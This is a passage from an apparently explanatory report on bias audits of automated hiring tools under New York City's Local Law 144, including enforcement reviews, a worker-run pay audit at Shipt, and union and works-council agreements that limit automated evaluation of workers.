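Of the 95 agents the tool put through, 38 (40%) would make good leaders, the same share as among all 200. The company could expect to do as well by choosing agents at random. The tool also rejected 42 agents who would have made good leaders. Its impact ratio is still 0.90 because the auditor compares results for men and women and doesn't examine what the tool rewards.

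A much better tool could have a worse ratio. If a company had given its male agents more chances to lead a shift, 40 of the men and 30 of the women might be ready for promotion. A tool that identified exactly those 70 people would have a ratio of 0.75. That low ratio might usefully lead someone to ask why fewer women had gained the experience, but it wouldn't show that the tool measured the wrong thing.

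Groves and colleagues explain in *Auditing Work* (2024) that under federal discrimination law, an employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 needs an additional justification for its selection method. The company that selects on "Hi" has a ratio of 0.90, so it would probably never have to give one.

The city's own example of an audit has the same gap. In it, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Of the 16 Hispanic men, 12 (75%) score above the median, but only three of the 12 Asian women (25%) do, a ratio of 0.33. The groups are so small that chance could explain much of the difference. The example doesn't define culture fit, and an auditor could follow it exactly without finding out what the score measures.

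### Pooled, missing and invented data

An audit can mislead even about differences between groups. The city lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if the employers are hiring for different kinds of jobs. Suppose a shop's version of a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, while a bank's selects 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. At each employer, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one is 0.67. Together they select 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, so the combined ratio is 1.00 and neither employer's disparity shows.

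Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's guidance because its worked example appears to merge data in this way. In their pymetrics data, too, the overall ratio hid lower ratios for some positions.

Many applicants also don't state their sex or race, and auditors must leave these applicants out of the calculation. Suppose the support desk's tool had also assessed 20 agents whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 / 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would drop from 0.90 to 0.75. If it had selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

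Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for real audits. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports, and 83% of the audits were missing the sex or race of some applicants. Where they knew how many applicants had missing information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because it puts all those applicants in the same group. When the researchers instead assumed that those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

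Auditors can use "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. The city hasn't set requirements for how to produce this data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually give similar results for every large group, whatever the tool does with real applicants.

None of the 116 audits examined a tool used only for promotion. Nearly all the evidence about how the law works therefore comes from hiring, even though the law also covers employees.

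### 391 employers and 18 audits

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and that only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

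These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use any such tool, or might use one but give more weight to an interview. It might also be using a covered tool illegally because it doesn't know about the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit it doesn't want to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the employer can tell whether it is complying.

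The search could have missed some documents. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send to applicants by email, and some audits were hard to find. When the researchers contacted the employers, two sent audits that the students had missed. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and other employers may behave differently.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools would help applicants only if the people who replaced the software judged them more fairly, and employers don't have to audit their human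 recruiters.

In the audits that employers did publish, Wright and colleagues found mostly favorable results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a single audit can contain more than a dozen ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count toward the 53%.

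Employers may also hold back bad results. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 might therefore decide that risking the fine is safer than publishing evidence that could be used to sue it.

### Why auditors find the law hard to apply

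Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but didn't think it worked well. One called it "the first pancake", which usually comes out badly but which a cook has to make before the others.

The auditors' most practical problem was getting data. The law places duties on employers, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the records. Some vendors refused to share them, citing trade secrets or the sensitivity of the data, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also hindered access. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the necessary data. Houston had a similar problem with SAS, the vendor of its teacher scores.

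A tool can favour men through their hobbies or choice of words even if it receives no data on applicants' sex. Some employers that had no information about applicants' race or sex wrongly argued that their tools therefore couldn't be biased. One employer without data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men. Auditors said that some people in the industry guess applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids it.

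An auditor who wanted to please a client could easily do so. One told the researchers that it would be very easy to select rows of data that gave "stellar results", but said they would never do it. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list the required data and the impact ratio itself among the problems they met. They work for Eticas.ai, which built software to help employers comply.

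Vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrow definition of the tools that need an audit, according to people who knew how the city drafted the law. Employers' groups had reason to want clear limits, because a very broad definition could cover trivial software. But under the final definition, whether a tool needs an audit depends on how much weight the employer gives its score, so one company may need an audit for a tool that another can use without one. An auditor or applicant can't see that weight from the software.

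### The state's review of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office checks how public agencies perform, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of them did not reach the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the very employer the complaint was about. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants who never received a notice would also have little reason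 to suspect that there was anything to complain about.

City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. An investigation might not confirm all of them. But the 32 companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so the check excluded employers that had published nothing.

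The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, citing limited resources and saying it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Both accounts of the review come from firms that sell services to employers, and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits.

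These changes could produce more and better audits in 2026, but they don't change the definition of a covered tool. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, bills in the state legislature would cover tools even when a human manager plays the main part in the decision. The bills would also let applicants and employees sue employers, vendors and developers.

### An audit that Shipt's workers ran themselves

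Workers at Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by Target, checked its pay algorithm without the company's help. Dana Calacci and Alex Pentland describe the project in *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (2022). Shipt had paid workers $5 plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it was replacing this with a formula that it said reflected the effort involved, but it didn't publish the details.

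Workers suspected that their pay had fallen, but each could see only their own orders. Calacci worked with the organisers to build a tool that extracted pay figures from screenshots of receipts sent by text message. If a worker received $10.80 for a $100 order that would have paid $12.50 under the old formula, the new formula cut their pay for that order by about 14%. Receipts from hundreds of workers can show whether a cut like this is a fluke or part of a pattern.

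More than 200 workers took part, and about 40% of them were earning less than they would have under the old formula. The sample wasn't random, and workers who thought they had lost money were probably more eager to send their receipts, so the true share across the company could have been lower. Still, the comparison gave workers better evidence than competing anecdotes. It also showed why they disagreed about the change, since many of them hadn't lost anything.

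The project gave the workers figures to use in their campaign, but it had no legal force. Shipt didn't have to publish its formula or go back to the old one. A New York employer can also keep using a tool after a bad audit. But the Shipt workers chose what to investigate, and their audit didn't depend on an employer deciding that the law covered its tool.

Ratings would be harder to audit than pay. Shipt's workers could compare their pay receipts with an old formula. TalentFinder's freelancers could pool their scores and perhaps find that late replies go with low scores, but they would have no correct score to compare them with. Pooling works best where workers can get precise records, as California's warehouse workers can by requesting their own speed data. Others have since built tools for the same purpose, including *FairFare* (2025), which crowdsources ride-hailing data for labour organisers.

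### What an audit of values would test

An auditor who wanted to know whether a tool applies the right standard would need different tests from those in Local Law 144. On the support desk, there could be four:

1. **The rubric.** The auditor takes real emails, changes "Hello" to "Hi" and leaves everything else alone. If the scores rise, the tool is rewarding the greeting, whether or not anybody wrote that down. The employer then has to defend the greeting as a sign of a good team leader or get rid of it.
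2. **Unstated trade-offs.** The auditor gives the tool pairs of agents where one is more caring and the other is faster. The three-part check that Pan and colleagues propose for a model's verdicts would show how often the tool names a winner that the employer's written weights don't support.
3. **Agreement with the people entitled to set the standard.** These people judge a random sample of pairs without seeing the tool's verdicts. Suppose the tool agrees with team leaders on 85 pairs out of 100 and with customers on 60. The auditor should publish both figures, because an average of 72.5 would hide whose standard the tool follows.
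4. **Effects over time.** The auditor repeats the tests after agents have had time to adapt. If nearly everyone now writes "Hi" and customers' problems get solved no more often than before, the tool has changed the agents' emails without improving their work.

The third test depends on who should set the standard, which an auditor has no special authority to decide. An employer might argue that only its managers are entitled to set it, while agents and customers might each want a say. An employer may also legitimately prefer speed to care. The auditor can report that a tool rewards speed more than the employer claims, but can't prove from the data that care matters more than speed.

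The impact ratio has the advantage that an auditor can calculate it without anybody agreeing on what makes a good team leader, and it can reveal that a tool rejects far more women than men. A values audit would also cost more, since people would have to judge a sample of work by hand. A values audit makes more sense as an addition to a bias audit than as a replacement.

The calculations required in the 116 audits cover none of these four tests. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, including a central collection of audits, better access for auditors and tests for more protected groups. The recommendations would also require employers to disclose who reviews an audit and how the company decides what to do about bias. These disclosures would identify some of the people responsible for a tool, but none of the recommendations requires a test of whether the tool rewards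 the right qualities.

Recent rules in other states also focus on discrimination. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025, and an Illinois law on employers' use of AI followed in January 2026. The Illinois law covers discipline and dismissal as well as hiring and promotion, so it applies to more employment decisions than New York City's does. If no protected group is worse off, neither state's rules require an employer to show that its idea of good work is sound.

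New York City's notice comes closest to revealing the standard, because employers must use it to name the characteristics that a tool assesses. But an employer can write "culture fit" without explaining what that means, and Wright and colleagues found only three notices that mentioned the types of data the tool collected and used.

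## Union contracts and works councils that limit automated evaluation

Shipt's workers could show that a new formula had cut pay for many of them, but they couldn't make the company negotiate over it. Before an automated system scores anyone, a recognised union can bargain for rules that bind the employer, and a German works council can block monitoring software until management agrees terms.

### What American union members say their contracts contain

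Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, surveyed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025 for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation. The survey asked whether their contract required the employer to do any of six things:

- notify workers before introducing electronic monitoring or automated tracking
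- explain how it will use the data
- limit what it collects
- give workers access to the data
- let workers correct the data
- let workers dispute decisions based on the data

Of the members surveyed, 38% reported at least one of these clauses. Notice was the most common, at 23%, and the others ranged from 18% for an explanation to 12% for correcting data. The survey didn't cover limits on discipline or a right to human review.

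Another 42% didn't know whether their contract had such a clause. About two-thirds of those who answered yes or no reported one, so the true share could be well above 38%. It could also be lower, because Hertel-Fernandez didn't check the answers against the contracts. Only 35% of the 56 respondents from the Communications Workers of America reported a clause, although the union says its call-centre contracts require limits on monitoring, according to a statement by Salaam. Some of the 56 probably work outside call centres, but others may have a protection they don't know about and so are unlikely to use.

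On a five-point scale, members who reported a clause scored 0.76 points higher for understanding how tracking tools affect their job and 1.03 points higher for having meaningful input into technology at work. Adjusted for demographics, industry and union, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.75. The clauses may have helped, but members who go to union meetings are probably more likely both to know their contract and to feel they have a say.

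The right to dispute a decision was associated with better understanding but not with a greater sense of influence. The right to correct data was associated with a greater sense of influence, even though a correction, like a successful dispute, affects only one person's record. These results therefore give little support to the idea that disputes don't add to people's sense of influence because winning one doesn't change the rules.

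### Clauses that limit what a score can do

The US Postal Service uses software called DOIS to estimate how long each letter carrier's work will take. Under a 2007 settlement with the carriers' union, DOIS projections "cannot be used as the sole basis for corrective action", according to The Postal Record's *Contract Talk* (2020). A 2011 settlement extended this rule to any similar tool, including future ones. A supervisor can discipline a carrier for missing office standards only with documented evidence of unacceptable conduct.

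Management kept control of the projection. In 2020 it told the union that DOIS would allow 60 seconds per parcel instead of 90. That cuts the projected time for a carrier with 100 parcels by 50 minutes, though the work is the same. The carrier can give a different estimate and ask for overtime or help, and the supervisor can't punish them just for taking longer than the software predicted. But their discussion still starts from a projection that makes the carrier look slower than before.

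The word "sole" also lets a supervisor add a weak second reason. Other contracts have explicit exceptions. The Teamsters union's agreement with TForce Freight, a trucking company, states that "No employee shall be disciplined solely based upon information derived from a GPS" or other technology. The clause doesn't protect workers who endanger people, or whose dishonesty or recklessness leads to a serious accident, according to Law Insider's *Computer Tracking Devices*.

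An exception for dishonesty can remove much of a contract's protection against firing based on tracking data. An older UPS contract, quoted in *Technology & Discipline* by TDU, a reform group within the Teamsters, barred the company from firing a driver for a first offence on GPS data alone, unless the driver had been dishonest. TDU reports in *Technology Harassment and "Dishonesty"* that UPS fired drivers for "falsification of records" over how they had recorded attempted deliveries. TDU was campaigning for stronger language and gives no count of these cases. When GPS places a van somewhere other than the recorded address, it can't show whether the driver lied or pressed the wrong button. If the company decides that the driver lied, the clause no longer applies, and the driver has to fight the dismissal afterwards.

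### A grievance over repair times

A union can use a grievance to challenge a measure instead of one worker's result, as a dispute at the Postal Service shows. In 1998 the service issued a bulletin with estimated repair times for its vehicle mechanics. The American Postal Workers Union (APWU) complained that it had received no notice and knew of no time studies behind the figures. It also raised a safety concern, because mechanics would no longer inspect brakes every six months.

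Suppose the bulletin allows two hours for a job and a mechanic takes three because a bolt has rusted. If a manager marks the mechanic down, an individual appeal might excuse the delay, but the next mechanic with a rusted bolt would have to file a separate appeal.

The union argued that the estimated repair times were "work-and-time standards" that broke the contract. Managers denied this and testified that nobody would face discipline solely for exceeding an estimate. The arbitrator, Shyam Das, officially denied the grievance in 2009 (APWU, 2009). He ruled that the Postal Service had not needed to give the union formal notice and could keep the times. But he also barred managers from using the times to discipline mechanics, evaluate their performance or gauge their pace, and from routinely making mechanics explain why a job ran over, according to APWU's *Vehicle Maintenance Estimated Repair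 Times Cannot Be Used for Discipline* (2026). These limits went further than the managers' promise and protected every mechanic.

It took about eleven years, and unions don't always do so well. In Goldberg (2017), an arbitration award about building and equipment maintenance, the Postal Service won the right to give local managers more discretion over maintenance times. Even a favourable ruling only helps workers if supervisors change what they do. In January 2026, the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Grievance Management* (2026) recommended ways to reduce recurring grievances, though it covered grievances of every kind.

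### The German right to co-decide

In Germany, unions usually negotiate pay and working hours for a company or an industry. Works councils, which are legally separate from unions, negotiate "works agreements" on workplace matters such as scheduling and performance monitoring.

An employer needs the works council's approval to introduce technology that can be used to monitor performance. This applies even if managers promise not to look at individual results, because the test is what the technology can do. If the council only had a right to be consulted, management could listen to its objections and go ahead anyway. Since 2021, employers have also had to pay for an expert to advise the council on AI.

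According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, Deutsche Telekom's management must consult works councils before buying new technology, and the two sides then decide together whether to ban a tool or negotiate over its use. The councils' agreements with management restrict supervisors' access to individual performance data and require supervisors to use it to develop staff rather than discipline them. Call-centre agents can also choose whether to use an AI assistant that looks up information during calls. Most use it and help correct its mistakes.

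Worker representatives can also limit automated evaluation by means other than co-decision. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2022) compared contact centres at two similar telecoms companies in Germany and Norway. Worker representatives in both countries protected employees' privacy and discretion, using different combinations of co-decision rights, data protection law and traditions of cooperation with management.

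### Sensors that could have scored every worker

The most detailed account of such a negotiation is *Between control and participation* by Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024). They studied a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees, which they call LogisticsCorp. LogisticsCorp wanted to use a small firm's software to analyse manual work. Workers wear sensors, and an algorithm identifies when they are walking, bending or lifting. The software then calculates measures such as walking distances, waiting times and the share of awkward movements. It could also monitor individuals in real time.

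LogisticsCorp first presented the project to its central works council, whose IT committee checked whether it complied with data protection law. The company and the council agreed to test the software at four sites if the local works councils consented. After both had seen in the pilot how the software worked, they signed an agreement on its use.

| | What workers obtained | What management kept |
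|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Anyone could refuse | Choosing which processes to measure |
| Collecting data | Anonymous data, with no recording during breaks | Detailed measurements over two weeks |
| Using the results | No individual performance monitoring | Comparing sites and using the best results to set targets for others |
| Deciding what to change | A survey about problems before the measurements | Interpreting the data and choosing the improvements |

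Some of the improvements probably made the work easier. Engineers proposed new layouts to reduce walking, and new racks where workers had to bend or reach too much. Management also promised not to cut jobs.

Anonymity protects workers from individual scores, but management can still set a tougher standard for everyone. Suppose the fastest site packs an order in an average of four minutes and another takes five. Management could make four minutes the target at both without knowing how fast any individual works. The slower site may have heavier goods or older workers, but the agreement gave its employees no formal say in whether the comparison was fair.

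Workers had some power while the company was collecting data. Engineers said that people who distrusted the project removed sensors or deliberately worked slowly, so management tried hard to win them over. Once management had the measurements, it no longer needed their help. Workers took no part in developing the improvements, and some called themselves "lab rats".

It is hard to tell how much the works council changed. Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that negotiations with the council and local managers persuaded head office to focus on improving processes instead of monitoring people. But head office started without specific cost-cutting targets and mainly wanted better data, so it might have avoided individual scores anyway. The researchers held all 16 formal interviews with managers, engineers and data scientists, and spoke to workers only informally. The agreement did, however,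 turn what might have been a passing preference into a rule that a future manager can't simply drop.

### Bargaining over the standard itself

With 60% of the weight on speed, the patient agent on the support desk (2 for speed, 9 for care) scored 4.8, just below the pass mark of 5. If she appeals and proves that the software timed her wrongly and her speed should be 3, her score rises to 5.4 and she passes. Another agent whose correct scores are 2 and 9 still fails, with no error to appeal. An agent can use an appeal to challenge how the employer applied its rule, but not the 60% weight, which is part of the rule.

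A union can ask for a different scoring rule. If it negotiates equal weights, every agent who scores 2 on one measure and 9 on the other gets 5.5 and passes. The union could also negotiate over what the employer records, which proxies the employer uses, where the pass mark is set and what happens to people who miss it.

Workers acting together can also find out things that individuals can't. Businesses must comply with California's new privacy rules on automated decisions by January 2027. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* suggests that thousands of workers could request information about how software evaluates them and use the combined answers in contract talks. Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas have already done something similar. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's account of American unions describes how they analysed records from the app that told them which room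 to clean next and won back control over the order.

Most of the agreements described here limit what data an employer collects or what it does with a low score, and none sets the weights in a rubric. The letter carriers came close to bargaining over the standard when they got the Postal Service to agree that there is "no set pace at which a carrier must walk", but this ruled out one possible standard without replacing it. None of the six clauses in Hertel-Fernandez's survey covers the choice of criteria either.

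Unions may avoid the subject because their members disagree about it. An agent who scores 8 for speed and 1 for care gets 5.2 under the employer's weights but only 4.5 under equal ones, so a union that wins equal weights helps the patient agent but lowers this one's score. Customers also have an interest in the result but take no part in the bargaining, although the CWA's technology committees try to prioritise uses that improve service.

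### Who gets to bargain, and when

Most American workers have no union to bargain for them. Even among union members, Hertel-Fernandez found no sign that contract clauses on monitoring were most common where workers were monitored most. For instance, retail workers reported above-average monitoring, but retail unions were among the least likely to have negotiated over it.

Consultation can also come too late, as it often did for union representatives in British call centres. An employer that has already paid for a system has a strong reason to keep it. In Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), David Espinosa Gutiérrez of UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions, argues that workers need information and a say before an employer introduces a system. The EU has given platform workers' representatives such rights, and he wants them extended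 to every industry. Unions hope for binding rules in the Quality Jobs Act, which the European Commission planned for December 2026.

Early access doesn't help much if representatives can't assess the software. LogisticsCorp needed several years to train its own engineers to use the system, so a few elected warehouse workers could hardly master it alone. The shop-floor workers accepted the project mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, not because they understood it. It helps if the employer pays for an expert. Unions can also learn from one another's agreements. The University of California, Berkeley, has compiled clauses on workplace technology from more than 175 of them, according to DAIR Institute's *Contract Language*.

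Employers can reasonably object that all this is slow and expensive. Deutsche Telekom's works council spent eight months studying new tools before negotiating rules for them, and a smaller company might have bought a chatbot and already replaced it in that time. Voluntary participation can also distort the data if the people who refuse to wear sensors work differently from those who agree.

Skipping the negotiation has drawbacks too. Talking to the works council before a purchase reduced Deutsche Telekom's risk of buying an expensive system that the council would then oppose. Its managers also reported fewer repeat calls about the same problem, and credited their deliberate approach to AI. This evidence comes from one company, and the CWA's research director co-wrote the account. At LogisticsCorp the practical case for negotiating was simpler, since the engineers couldn't get useful measurements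 from workers who took the sensors off.
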